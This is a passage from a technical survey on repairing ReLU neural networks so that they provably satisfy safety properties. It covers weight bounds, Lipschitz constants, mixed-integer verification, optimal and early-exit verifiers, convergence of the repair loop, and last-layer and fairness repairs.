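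Both bounds rely on J(θₖ) ≤ J*, which requires a *global* solution of the outer problem. A local minimiser of the distance can be very far from the original weights. In the one-weight example with unbounded inputs, original weight 0 and objective |θ|, the cuts from x = 0 and x = 1 leave the weights θ ≤ −1 and θ ≥ 2. A global solver returns −1, and the loop ends. A local solver that stays among the positive weights returns 2, which is a local minimiser, then 3, 4 and so on. With inputs between −B and B it would stop, but at distance B + 1 from the original weight, even though there is a safe weight at distance 1.

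A tool that trains by gradient descent therefore needs an explicit limit, either a ball ‖θ − θ⁰‖ ≤ R or a box that limits each weight separately. This makes Θ compact regardless of the objective or the quality of the solver. The limit is easy to enforce after a training step by clipping each weight to its interval or, if the weight vector has left the ball, moving it back to the surface. *NNrepair* (2021), a repair tool that solves for weight changes symbolically, adds constraints that keep each change small.

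An explicit limit does not help the solver find weights that satisfy the cuts. In the example, the cuts and the limit |θ| ≤ 10 together eventually rule out all positive weights, and the solver must jump to θ ≤ −1 across a gap where every weight violates a cut. If it fails, it may wrongly report that no repair exists. A limit that is too tight may also exclude every safe network.

### Choosing the radius

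For many properties, a safe network is available without any search. Set all the weights of the last layer to zero and set its bias to some allowed output y°. The network then returns y° for every input, so it is safe, though useless. Since the earlier layers are unchanged, its distance from the original network is

R = √(‖W‖² + ‖b − y°‖²),

where W and b are the original last-layer weights and biases, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. A ball of this radius is certain to contain a safe network. If the cost is the distance itself, the ball also contains the best repair. With any other cost the best repair may lie outside, and the loop then finds at most the best one inside.

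In the two-neuron network of Zavatteri and colleagues, the last layer has weights −1 and 5 and bias 2, and an output of zero is allowed. This gives R = √(1 + 25 + 4), or about 5.5. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has 250 weights and 5 biases. If no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value and no bias has to move by more than 1, then R is at most √255, or about 16.

The construction requires one output that is allowed at every input in the specification. Robustness around images of different digits meets this requirement only because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues allow the correct digit to tie for the highest score, so giving every digit the same score satisfies the property. If the property required the correct digit to score strictly higher than the others, no constant output would satisfy it, and R would have to come from another network that a verifier has certified as safe.

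*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) reports that the repair problem sometimes had no solution when only the last layer was changed. If the same output is allowed for every input and the last layer is free to change, the problem always has a solution, because the network can give that output for every input.

### Continuity and strict inequalities

The safety value of a ReLU network is already continuous in the weights and the input together, so continuity needs no remedy. The recipe for building it does require closed inequalities, meaning "at least" and "at most" rather than "more than" and "less than". If f is continuous, the set where f(y) ≥ 0 contains its boundary, so no continuous satisfaction function can represent a strict inequality exactly. A strict inequality can also leave no best repair. The one-neuron network max(0, wx) from the previous section had the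 best repair w = 1/2 when outputs of at most 1/2 were allowed. If the outputs had to be strictly less than 1/2, then w = 0.49 would be allowed, 0.499 would be better, 0.4999 better still, and so on.

There are two ways to replace a strict inequality such as y₁ < y₂. The weaker replacement, y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0, also allows ties. The formal version of φ2 uses it for the requirement that "clear of conflict" never have the largest score. The stronger replacement, y₂ − y₁ ≥ ε for a small positive ε, implies the original requirement but may exclude a few acceptable networks. Boetius and colleagues use such a constant in their experiments, setting it to 0.0001 for most repairs and to 0.01 in their exact method for linear models, where it guards against rounding errors.

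### How fast the safety value can change

Continuity alone does not say how much a small change in the weights can affect safety. A Lipschitz constant does. It is a number L such that, for every input x in X and all weights θ and θ′ in Θ,

|g(θ,x) − g(θ′,x)| ≤ L·‖θ − θ′‖.

The worst-case value φ then obeys the same bound. Unlike the constant in the earlier discussion of test grids, which bounds the effect of changing the input, L bounds the effect of changing the weights. No such L exists for the set of all weights, because in a·max(0, bx) the effect of changing b grows with a. L always exists if the weights are restricted to a ball or box, and L and R together will later give a bound on the number of rounds.

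Let N(x) = a·max(0, bx + c) + e, with x between −1 and 1 and all four weights between −2 and 2. The distance between two sets of weights is the largest change in any single weight. Since max(0, bx + c) is at most 4, changing a by δ changes the output by at most 4δ. Changing b or c by δ changes it by at most 2δ each, and changing e by δ changes it by δ. The Lipschitz constant is therefore L = 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. No smaller constant works, because the output changes at this rate near a = b = c = 2 and x = 1. For a property such as N(x) ≤ 1, the safety value 1 − N(x) has the same constant.

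For larger networks, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* changes one weight at a time and bounds how much each later layer can amplify the change. Suppose that the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that no weight exceeds B in absolute value, where B ≥ 1. With ℓ hidden layers, a widest layer of w neurons and n weights in total, each output has a Lipschitz constant of at most

(2Bw)^ℓ · n.

For the one-neuron network this gives 4 · 4 = 16, not far above the exact value of 9. For an ACAS Xu network with inputs scaled to this range and B = 1, it gives 100⁶ · 13,305, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. Property φ2 compares two scores, which doubles the bound. If the weights may also move anywhere in a ball of radius 16, B rises to 17 and the bound becomes about 6 × 10²³. A convergence proof can use a constant this large, but it is useless for predicting how long a repair will take. Because the bound depends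 on the sixth power of B, a smaller ball reduces it quickly.

Part of the excess comes from measuring distance between the weights directly. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, point out that rescaling two layers can move the weights arbitrarily far without changing the function. In a·max(0, bx), the weights (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) differ by 3.75 in each entry but define the same function. They instead compare the products of the weights along each path from input to output. Here the product is 1 for both, so the distance is zero. Their bound holds only if no weight switches sign between the two networks, and a repair may well switch some.

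## Finding the worst input

If the inputs and weights are bounded and the safety value is continuous, every network has a worst input. The loop still has to find it, and the convergence proof assumes that this inner problem is solved globally. For a ReLU network, software can compute a global solution because the network is linear except where a neuron switches on or off. The search can take exponential time, so it matters how exact the solution must be for the proof to hold.

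### One neuron as linear inequalities

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle very large ones quickly. With the weights fixed, everything in a network except the ReLU fits this form. Let z be the number that enters a neuron and y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose that z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

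y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. So the switch a indicates whether the neuron is active. Encoding every neuron this way turns the inner problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

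The limits l and u come from tracing the input limits through the layers. If they show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, its switch has only one possible value and the encoding can drop it. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) calls such neurons stable. The encoding then needs one switch per unstable neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it needs at most 300 switches, which have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings.

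The safety value must be linear too. For property φ2 it is the largest of the scores y₂ to y₅, minus y₁. The solver can handle this maximum linearly by adding a variable t, constraining it to be at least as large as each of the four scores, and minimising t − y₁. At the minimum, t equals the largest score. If the safety value is a minimum of several expressions, the solver can minimise each one separately and keep the lowest result.

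### Branch and bound

Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying all the settings. They first let every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This relaxed problem allows everything the original allows, so its minimum is a lower bound on the worst-case value φ(θ). An upper bound is easier to get, because the safety value at any input in X is at least φ(θ).

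If the two bounds differ, the solver picks a neuron and splits the problem into two branches, one with the neuron inactive and one with it active. Each branch has its own relaxation and lower bound. The solver discards a branch if its lower bound is above the lowest safety value found so far, because that branch cannot contain the worst input. Once every neuron in a branch has a fixed state, the relaxation is exact, so the search always ends.

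The tent function from the discussion of test grids makes a small example. Take an input between −2 and 2 and the network

N(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

Its output is zero except for a tent of height 1 centred on x = 0. If the property requires outputs of at most 1/2, the safety value is 1/2 − N(x), and the worst-case value is −1/2. Branch and bound reaches it in two splits:

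| Fixed neurons | Inputs | Lower bound | Best safety value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 to 2 | −3/2 | −1/2, at x = 0 |
| First inactive | −2 to −1 | 1/2 (discard) | −1/2 |
| First active | −1 to 2 | −5/6 | −1/2 |
| First active, third inactive | −1 to 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| First and third active | 1 to 2 | 1/2 (discard) | −1/2 |

The first lower bound is too low because the relaxation is loose. At x = 0, it lets the first neuron output 3/2 instead of 1 and the third neuron output 1/2 instead of 0. Each split narrows the range of inputs and therefore the limits l and u, which tightens the relaxation.

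For a neuron that receives a single number z, with nothing else known about z, this is the tightest convex relaxation. Real neurons combine several inputs, and the encoding's relaxation is then no longer the tightest. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 0), the true output and the output under the tightest convex relaxation are both 0, but the encoding's relaxation allows 0.25. The excess can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and looser bounds lead to more branches.

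### How much harder than verification?

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Finding the worst input is at least as hard, because the sign of φ(θ) determines whether the network is safe. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a bisection search for the worst-case safety value. Each step uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input has a value below some number d, then halves the interval that must contain the worst case. Shrinking an interval of width 10 to 0.0001 takes only 17 checks, but each may take hours, and they repeat some of the same work. It is usually better to change the verifier so that it keeps searching after it finds a counterexample and uses the lowest value found so far to help discard other branches.

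Strong and colleagues made this change to Marabou, a verifier that implements the Reluplex algorithm. They tested it on 180 problems, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours per problem. The modified Marabou solved 97 problems, bisection solved 82, and MIPVerify, a tool that gives the mixed-integer encoding to a solver, solved 90. On another 180 problems, with networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small image, MIPVerify solved all of them and the modified Marabou solved 126. Even on networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, the tools often failed to find an exact worst input within two hours on one processor, and a repair loop may need one in every round.

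### What current tools return

An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, while an optimal verifier continues until it finds the worst one. Both always find a counterexample if one exists. Boetius and colleagues distinguish them from falsifiers, which also search for counterexamples but may miss them. Any counterexample a falsifier returns is real, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

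Optimal verifiers are rare, and the field's main competition does not reward developers for building them. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or any valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so a violation of 0.001 earns as many points as the worst one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the same scoring a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. None of the thirteen tool descriptions from 2026 includes a guarantee of finding the worst input.

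| Tool | What it returns for an unsafe network |
|---|---|
| MIPVerify; Marabou with the optimising extension | A worst input, if the search finishes |
| ERAN, as modified by Boetius and colleagues | A worst input or the first counterexample, depending on the setting |
| NNV (fifth in 2026) | A counterexample; its exact analysis can also construct the complete set of them |
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT (first to fourth in 2026) | A counterexample of any size |
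| SobolBox (twelfth in 2026) | Possibly a counterexample; it is a falsifier and cannot prove safety |

Many of these tools could become optimal verifiers without a new algorithm. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, already uses branch and bound. NNV's exact analysis computes the network's possible outputs as a union of convex sets, and Strong and colleagues point out that solving one linear program per set then gives the worst value. They expect this to be faster than ordinary verification in some cases, because checking whether a set lies within the allowed outputs can require solving several.

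Slight counterexamples can also depend on how a program rounds numbers. An input that barely violates the property in one program may satisfy it in another. Ladner and colleagues describe new checks for such cases, in which the organisers run each submitted input through one fixed version of the network software. A counterexample that meets the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof of safety. A repair loop that collects violations this small may be correcting rounding errors.

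### Why any counterexample is not enough

Slight counterexamples can also stop the loop from converging, even for a linear model. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network that has one weight, N(x) = θ − x. Its outputs must be at least zero for every x between 0 and 1, and the cost is the size of the weight:

minimise |θ| subject to θ − x ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1.

The best repair is θ = 1. If θ is less than 1, the worst input is x = 1, and an optimal verifier returns it in the first round. The cut is then θ ≥ 1, and the loop ends with the best repair.

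An early-exit verifier may return any input above the current θ. Suppose that in round N it returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). The loop starts at θ = 0, the first counterexample is 1/6, and the outer problem moves θ to 1/6, the cheapest weight that satisfies the cut. The next counterexample is 1/4, and θ moves there. Every later counterexample again lies just above the current weight:

| Round N | θ before the cut | Counterexample | Violation found | Worst violation | Violation found ÷ worst |
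|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.1667 | 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.8333 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.4091 | 0.4167 | 0.0076 | 0.5909 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | 0.0001 | 0.5099 | 0.0002 |

The loop never stops, and θ tends to 1/2. The network at θ = 1/2 is unsafe for every input above 1/2, with a worst-case value of −1/2. Both sets are compact, the functions are continuous and the outer solutions are global, so the theorem's condition on the inner solution is the only one that fails. The proof uses the safety value at the counterexample as a lower bound for the values at all other inputs, but here some inputs have lower values.

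This is an unlucky run. If the verifier instead picked a counterexample uniformly at random between θ and 1, the worst violation would halve on average in each round, and θ would tend to 1 without reaching it. But real verifiers follow fixed search rules, and those rules don't prevent a long series of slight violations.

In 2011 Alexander Mitsos published a global method for semi-infinite programs and claimed that it would converge as long as each round found some violated constraint. Harwood and colleagues refuted the claim eight years later with a small example: maximise u between −1 and 1, subject to 2u ≤ y for every y between −1 and 1. The solution is u = −1/2, but if the inner solver always returns y = u, the loop produces u = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and converges to 0.

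### A fixed fraction of the worst violation

In the same note, Harwood and colleagues show what is enough. Choose a fraction α between 0 and 1, and require every counterexample to satisfy

g(θₖ,xₖ) ≤ α·φ(θₖ).

Both sides are negative, so the violation found must be at least α times the worst one. With α = 1/2, a counterexample half as bad as the worst is enough. α may be small, but it must stay the same throughout the run. In the failed run above, the ratio of the violation found to the worst one in round N is 2/((N + 2)(N + 3)), which eventually falls below any fixed α.

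Only one step of the convergence proof changes. The violations found still shrink to zero as the weights get closer together. The worst violation is at most 1/α times the violation found, so it also shrinks to zero, and the limit point is safe. The proof that limit points are optimal does not change, because it depends on the outer problem.

This looks like a condition nobody can check, since it refers to a worst violation that the solver has not computed. Branch and bound can check it all the same. At any moment the solver has a lower bound L on φ(θ) and a counterexample with safety value U, and φ(θ) lies between them. If

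U ≤ α·L,

then U ≤ α·φ(θ) as well, because L ≤ φ(θ), and the solver may stop. In the tent example, the counterexample x = 0 is available from the start, with U = −1/2. The first lower bound is −3/2, which certifies only a third of the worst violation. After one split the lower bound is −5/6, which certifies three fifths. A solver with α = 1/2 could stop there and skip the second split.

The rule saves the most work in the early rounds, when the violations are large. Later, the solver needs tighter bounds before it can stop. If the worst violation is 0.001 and a solver with α = 1/2 has found it, the solver must still raise the lower bound to within 0.001 of it. Proving that the final network is safe requires a lower bound of zero or more, and a small α saves no work in that proof.

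In convex problems the effect on speed is also known. Oustry and Cerulli (2023), in *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, study an inner solver with a relative error of at most δ, which therefore finds at least a fraction α = 1 − δ of the worst violation. They assume that the safety value is linear in the weights, that the cost is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola) and that a strictly safe network exists. After k rounds, the cost is then below that of the best repair by at most

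C / ((1 − δ)²·(k + 2)),

where C depends on the problem but not on δ. An error of 10 percent raises this bound by less than a quarter, and an error of 50 percent makes it four times as large. If each search becomes much cheaper in return, the extra rounds may be worth it. No such rate is available for a network whose layers all change at once.

A fixed additive error bound gives a weaker guarantee than a relative one. If the solver only guarantees a safety value within δ of the worst, that is, g(θₖ,xₖ) ≤ φ(θₖ) + δ, the violations found still shrink to zero, but this shows only that φ(θ*) ≥ −δ at a limit point θ*, so θ* may be unsafe by up to δ. The loop can also stop too early. In the one-weight problem with δ = 0.1, the solver may return x = 0.9 in the first round, which moves θ to 0.9. It may then return x = 0.9 again, where the safety value is now 0, within 0.1 of the true worst-case value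 of −0.1. If the loop stops because this input shows no violation, it returns an unsafe network. The bisection search of Strong and colleagues, which stops at a gap of 0.0001, has this kind of error, so a tool that uses it should confirm the sign of φ(θ) separately before it declares a network safe.

### Optimal and early-exit verifiers in practice

Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier in actual repairs. They modified ERAN, which combines fast approximate bounds with a mixed-integer solver, to run in both modes. In early-exit mode, the solver stops at the first point whose safety value is below a small negative threshold. In optimal mode, it continues until it proves that no worse input exists. For ACAS Xu, ERAN also splits the input region into smaller boxes. The early-exit mode stops once one box yields a counterexample, while the optimal mode searches every box. Each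 search returned only one counterexample, so that the number returned could not affect the comparison. *SpecRepair*'s penalty training then removed that counterexample.

The test set had four parts:

- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2.
- 50 repairs of a small image classifier for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). Each had to make it robust around 25 training images, with pixel changes of up to 0.03.
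- 100 repairs of a 20-neuron network that predicts whether two particles will collide (CollisionDetection). Each had to make it robust around ten inputs.
- 50 small networks from database indexes. Each predicts which of 304 blocks contains a given key, and it may be wrong by at most one block.

Each repair had a time limit of three hours for the larger networks, ACAS Xu and MNIST, and one hour for CollisionDetection and the index networks. On the larger networks, repair was usually faster with the early-exit verifier. The optimal verifier more often needed fewer rounds on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CollisionDetection, but its longer searches usually added more time than the fewer rounds saved. On the index networks, both verifiers needed the same number of rounds. Total times for CollisionDetection and the index networks rarely differed by more than 30 seconds between the two verifiers.

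The same experiments included two falsifiers. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) follows the gradient of the safety value from ten random starting points. SpecAttack, the falsifier from *SpecRepair*, treats the search as a global optimisation problem. In these runs the loop used the falsifier until it found nothing more, and then switched to the early-exit verifier. Successful repairs were as follows:

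| Repairs | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | BIM, then early-exit | SpecAttack, then early-exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (34) | 28 | 34 | – | 34 |
| MNIST (50) | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CollisionDetection (100) | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Index networks (50) | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

The optimal verifier's failures on ACAS Xu and MNIST were timeouts. On the two smaller kinds of network, the success counts differed because training could remove some sets of counterexamples but not others. Boetius and colleagues found that none of the failed repairs had run for an exceedingly high number of rounds, so nothing suggested that the loop was running forever, even with the early-exit verifier. Using the worst inputs did not produce better networks either. Repaired ACAS Xu networks recommended the same action as the originals on about 99.6 percent of test inputs with either verifier, and MNIST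 accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two.

These results are consistent with the one-weight example, which shows only that an early-exit verifier *can* mislead the loop. The experiments also tightened every cut by 0.0001, and a fixed margin is enough to prevent an endless series of ever smaller violations. The optimal verifier's counterexamples did save rounds, so a faster optimal verifier could change the timing comparison.

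On MNIST, BIM was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and could find larger violations. Repair with BIM was the fastest method in 70 percent of the MNIST cases, against 26 percent for the early-exit verifier alone. The optimal verifier was never the fastest. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, but SpecAttack did and was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier. SpecAttack scales badly with the number of inputs, so it gave no advantage on images, which have 784 pixels each.

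SpecAttack made the search ten times faster but did not speed up the whole repair as much, because some ACAS Xu repairs took more rounds and in some the final verifier calls took longer than without a falsifier. After repair with SpecAttack, the network N₂,₇ gave the same recommendation as the original on only 14.5 percent of test inputs, compared with 99.5 percent after repair with the early-exit verifier alone. Its scores had changed by only 0.16 on average, however, so many of the original scores were probably nearly tied. The choice of counterexamples can evidently affect which safe network the training produces.

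### Falsifier first, verifier last

The experiments support using a falsifier to supply the cuts while counterexamples are easy to find, and switching to a verifier when the falsifier finds none. *SpecRepair* already worked this way, and Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that it typically needed the verifier only once, for the final proof. They also found that repairs succeeded more often when the falsifier continued to a minimum instead of stopping at the first negative value. This fits with BIM's results on MNIST, since both indicate that a large violation is valuable if it takes almost no computation to find.

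The loop needs a verifier because a falsifier can miss violations. Strong and colleagues compared three gradient-based searches with the exact optimum. The typical search took less than half a second and often came close, but in some cases the gap was substantial. Mutapcic and Boyd likewise note that approximate worst-case searches work well in practice but cannot establish that a design is safe. Adding random starting points raises the chance of finding a violation but cannot prove that none exists. If the verifier times out, the loop has neither a proof nor a new cut, and the network's safety remains unknown.

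A falsifier that keeps finding slight violations could also keep the verifier from ever running, and the loop would then behave like the one-weight example. Limiting the number of consecutive falsifier rounds prevents this. Suppose the loop never stops and every tenth round, for example, uses branch and bound with a fixed fraction α. Each network in those rounds satisfies the cuts from all earlier branch-and-bound rounds, so the convergence argument applies to those rounds by themselves. The limit points of these networks are safe, and they are also optimal if the outer solutions are global. The falsifier's cuts do no harm because they never remove a safe network.

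## Removing counterexamples by changing only the last layer

When repair changes only the last layer of an ACAS Xu network, standard optimization software can often find a global minimizer of the outer problem and prove that it is global. No practical method guarantees a global minimizer when all 13,305 weights can change.

### Fixed features make the output linear

Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces at input x, usually called the features of x. The last layer has no ReLU, so the score of class j is

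yⱼ(x) = wⱼ·h(x) + bⱼ,

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias for that class. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the features of a given counterexample are fixed numbers, however complicated the function h may be. The score at that input is therefore affine in the last-layer weights, that is, a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

Suppose the property requires the correct class i to score at least as high as every other class. The cut from a counterexample x is then

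(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ ≥ 0 for every j ≠ i.

Each of these inequalities restricts the weights to a half-space, so with ten digits, one counterexample adds nine half-spaces. If the cost is the squared distance from the original weights, the outer problem is a convex quadratic program. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, or the largest of them, it is a linear program. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* uses the linear version. A linear regression model is the special case with no hidden layers, and Boetius and colleagues report that their quadratic-programming method for it surpasses earlier repair methods.

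A last-layer repair can meet every condition of the convergence theorem. The outer solver returns a global minimiser, and the distance objective keeps the weights bounded as long as a safe network exists. The inner problem is still a mixed-integer program over all the hidden neurons, but only its objective changes between rounds. The constraints describing those neurons stay the same, so the solver can reuse the bounds on each neuron.

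### A repair with two cuts

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y(x) = a + bx + c·max(0, 2x − 1).

The network's two features are x and max(0, 2x − 1), and its last-layer weights (a, b, c) are originally (0.5, −2, 0.6). The property requires y(x) ≥ 0 on the whole interval. The repair minimizes the squared change in the weights.

| Cuts | Weights (a, b, c) | Cost | y(0) | y(1/2) | y(1) |
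|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, −2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 1 | (0.8, −1.7, 0.9) | 0.27 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.85, −1.7, 0.85) | 0.275 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The worst input for the original network is x = 1, which gives the cut a + b + c ≥ 0. The three weights add up to −0.9, so the smallest change that satisfies the cut adds 0.3 to each. After this change, the worst input is x = 1/2, where the output is −0.05, so the second cut is a + b/2 ≥ 0.

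The cheapest change that satisfies both cuts is

0.25·(1, 1, 1) + 0.1·(1, ½, 0) = (0.35, 0.3, 0.25).

The vectors on the left contain the coefficients of the two cuts. Both cuts hold with equality and both multipliers, 0.25 and 0.1, are positive, which proves that no smaller change satisfies the cuts. For any last-layer weights, the output is a straight line on each of the intervals [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1], so checking the three points in the table is enough. The network is safe, and the loop stops with the best last-layer repair.

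### Properties joined by "or"

Property φ2 of ACAS Xu has a different form. It forbids "clear of conflict" from having the largest score, so at each input at least one of the other four scores must be as large as y₁. The cut is a union of four half-spaces:

y₂ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₁ or y₄ ≥ y₁ or y₅ ≥ y₁.

The last-layer weights that violate the requirement at a counterexample form a convex set, and the cut allows only weights outside that set. The outer problem is therefore nonconvex, even though every score is affine in the weights.

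Suppose a counterexample has scores y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0.2 and y₃ = 0, where y₂ and y₃ are the only rivals, and a repair may change only the rivals' biases. Raising y₂ by 0.8 satisfies the cut, and so does raising y₃ by 1. Both repairs are local minimisers of the distance, but only the first is global. Averaging the two repairs gives y₂ = 0.6 and y₃ = 0.5, which violates the cut.

A solver can still find the global minimiser by choosing, for each counterexample, which rival output must be at least y₁. Each combination of choices gives a convex quadratic program. Ten counterexamples give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, although branch and bound can usually discard many of them together. If the solver finishes, the convergence theorem still applies. It is quicker to choose one rival in advance and require, say, y₅ ≥ y₁ at every input in the property's region. The problem is then convex and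 every solution satisfies φ2, but the cuts also exclude networks that satisfy φ2 through different rivals at different inputs, so the result may no longer be the global minimiser of the original problem.

In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) solve a repair of this type with binary variables. They require a network that makes yes-or-no decisions to give the same decision for all versions of a person that differ only in a sensitive attribute such as age or gender. Its output must therefore be non-negative for all versions or negative for all of them, and one binary variable per person selects which. Their tool, ProF, first trains the earlier layers to bring the features of similar people closer together, then freezes those layers and repairs the last one. In nine tests on four datasets, each repairing the network's decisions for 100 people,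 it removed every violation for those people. On average, a repair took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

ProF encloses the possible features in a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, and uses linear programming duality to avoid an exchange loop. The smallest output over the polytope equals the largest value of a second linear program, so the smallest output is at least zero exactly when the second program has a solution with value at least zero. That condition is jointly linear in the weights and the second program's variables, so finitely many constraints cover the whole region.

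The polytope usually contains combinations of feature values that no input produces, which makes the repair larger than necessary. In an example by Ma and colleagues, the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and each feature lies between 0 and 14. No input brings both features to 14, but a box that bounds each feature separately includes that point. Making the output non-negative over the box takes a total weight change of 0.129. The total falls to 0.098 with the tighter polytope that ProF uses, and to 0.075 with only the feature values that real inputs produce. An exchange loop would find the 0.075 repair, because its cuts come from real inputs.

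### Bounds on the cost

Because each outer problem is solved to global optimality, its optimal value is a lower bound on the objective value of every last-layer repair. In the two-cut example, this bound is already 0.27 after the first cut.

Mutapcic and Boyd show how to get an upper bound as well. If every cut is affine in the weights, the worst-case value φ is a minimum of affine functions and therefore concave, which means that its graph never falls below the straight segment between two of its points. Let θₖ be the current, unsafe weights, with a violation of v, and let θ_s be a strictly safe network with worst-case value s > 0. The mixture

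(s·θₖ + v·θ_s) / (s + v)

then has a worst-case value of at least zero, so it is safe.

In the example, the weights (0.5, 0, 0) give a constant output of 0.5, so s = 0.5. After the first cut, the violation is v = 0.05. The mixture is about (0.773, −1.545, 0.818), which is safe and has an objective value of 0.329. So after one cut, the user has a safe network and knows that the best repair has an objective value between 0.27 and 0.329. With φ2, this construction can fail because a mixture of two safe networks may be unsafe.

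Convexity also keeps linearised cuts valid, so the outer problem can include either a curved constraint itself (a curved cut) or a tangent to it (a flat cut). *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming* (Mehrotra and Papp, 2013) compares the two. Curved cuts make each outer problem harder to solve, but a method with flat cuts may need very many of them when there are many variables. Mehrotra and Papp consider the trade-off problem-dependent, and give one example in which the curved version still works well as the dimension grows but the flat version fails.

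### Discarding old cuts

The outer problem grows with every round, but if it is convex, we can safely shrink it by discarding cuts that the current solution satisfies strictly. Removing these cuts does not change the feasible set near the solution, so the solution remains a local minimiser and, by convexity, a global one.

The squared-distance cost gives a short convergence proof. The weights θₖ are the closest point to the original weights θ⁰ in a convex set, even after the slack cuts have gone. At θₖ, the direction back to θ⁰ makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction to any other point of the set. The next weights also lie in that set, so by Pythagoras

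J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ J(θₖ) + ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

In the two-cut example this holds with equality: the second step has squared length 0.005, and the cost rises from 0.27 to 0.275.

The objective never exceeds J*, its value at the best repair, so the squared steps add up to at most J* and the steps shrink to zero. The new weights satisfy the cut that the old ones violated, so the old violation was at most L times the length of the step, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the safety value in the weights. The violations therefore shrink to zero too. As long as every violation exceeds some tolerance δ, every step is longer than δ/L, so there can be at most L²J*/δ² such rounds. The number of weights does not appear in this bound, but the bound is loose. With L = √3 and δ = 0.01, it allows 8,250 rounds in an example that needs two cuts.

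Without convexity, discarding slack cuts can make the loop run forever. In one example, a single weight θ lies between −1 and 1, the cost is −|θ|, and the safety value is 1/2 − xθ for inputs x between −1 and 1. The safe weights run from −1/2 to 1/2.

Suppose the first outer solution is θ = 1. The worst input is x = 1, which gives the cut θ ≤ 1/2. Minimizing the objective under this cut gives θ = −1, where the cut is slack, so the loop discards the cut. The worst input is now x = −1, which gives the cut θ ≥ −1/2. Minimizing under this cut gives θ = 1 again, where the cut is slack, so the loop discards it too. The weight alternates between 1 and −1, and the objective value stays at −1. If the loop keeps both cuts, the next solution is 1/2 or −1/2 and the loop stops.

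This is why Blankenship and Falk allowed cuts to be dropped only in the convex case. A repair tool for φ2 should keep all its cuts, even if it changes only the last layer.

### Staying away from the edge of the cuts

The plain loop tends to choose weights on the boundary of the latest cuts and may jump a long way between rounds. Because the problem is convex, two common remedies are available. A regularised (or proximal) method adds γ‖θ − θₖ‖² to the objective to discourage long jumps. A barrier method subtracts a small multiple of the logarithm of each cut's safety value, so the objective rises steeply as the weights approach the boundary of a cut.

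Central methods aim for the interior directly. In the notation of repair, the method of Mehrotra and Papp keeps the cost U of the best safe network found so far and solves

maximise σ subject to J(θ) + σ ≤ U and g(θ,xⱼ) ≥ sⱼσ for every counterexample xⱼ,

where the sⱼ are chosen positive numbers. The new weights must therefore cost at least σ less than the best safe network and clear every cut by an amount proportional to σ. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds a cut. Otherwise it has found a cheaper safe network and lowers U. It stops when σ reaches zero. It can also discard a slack cut once σ has fallen by a chosen factor since the cut was added.

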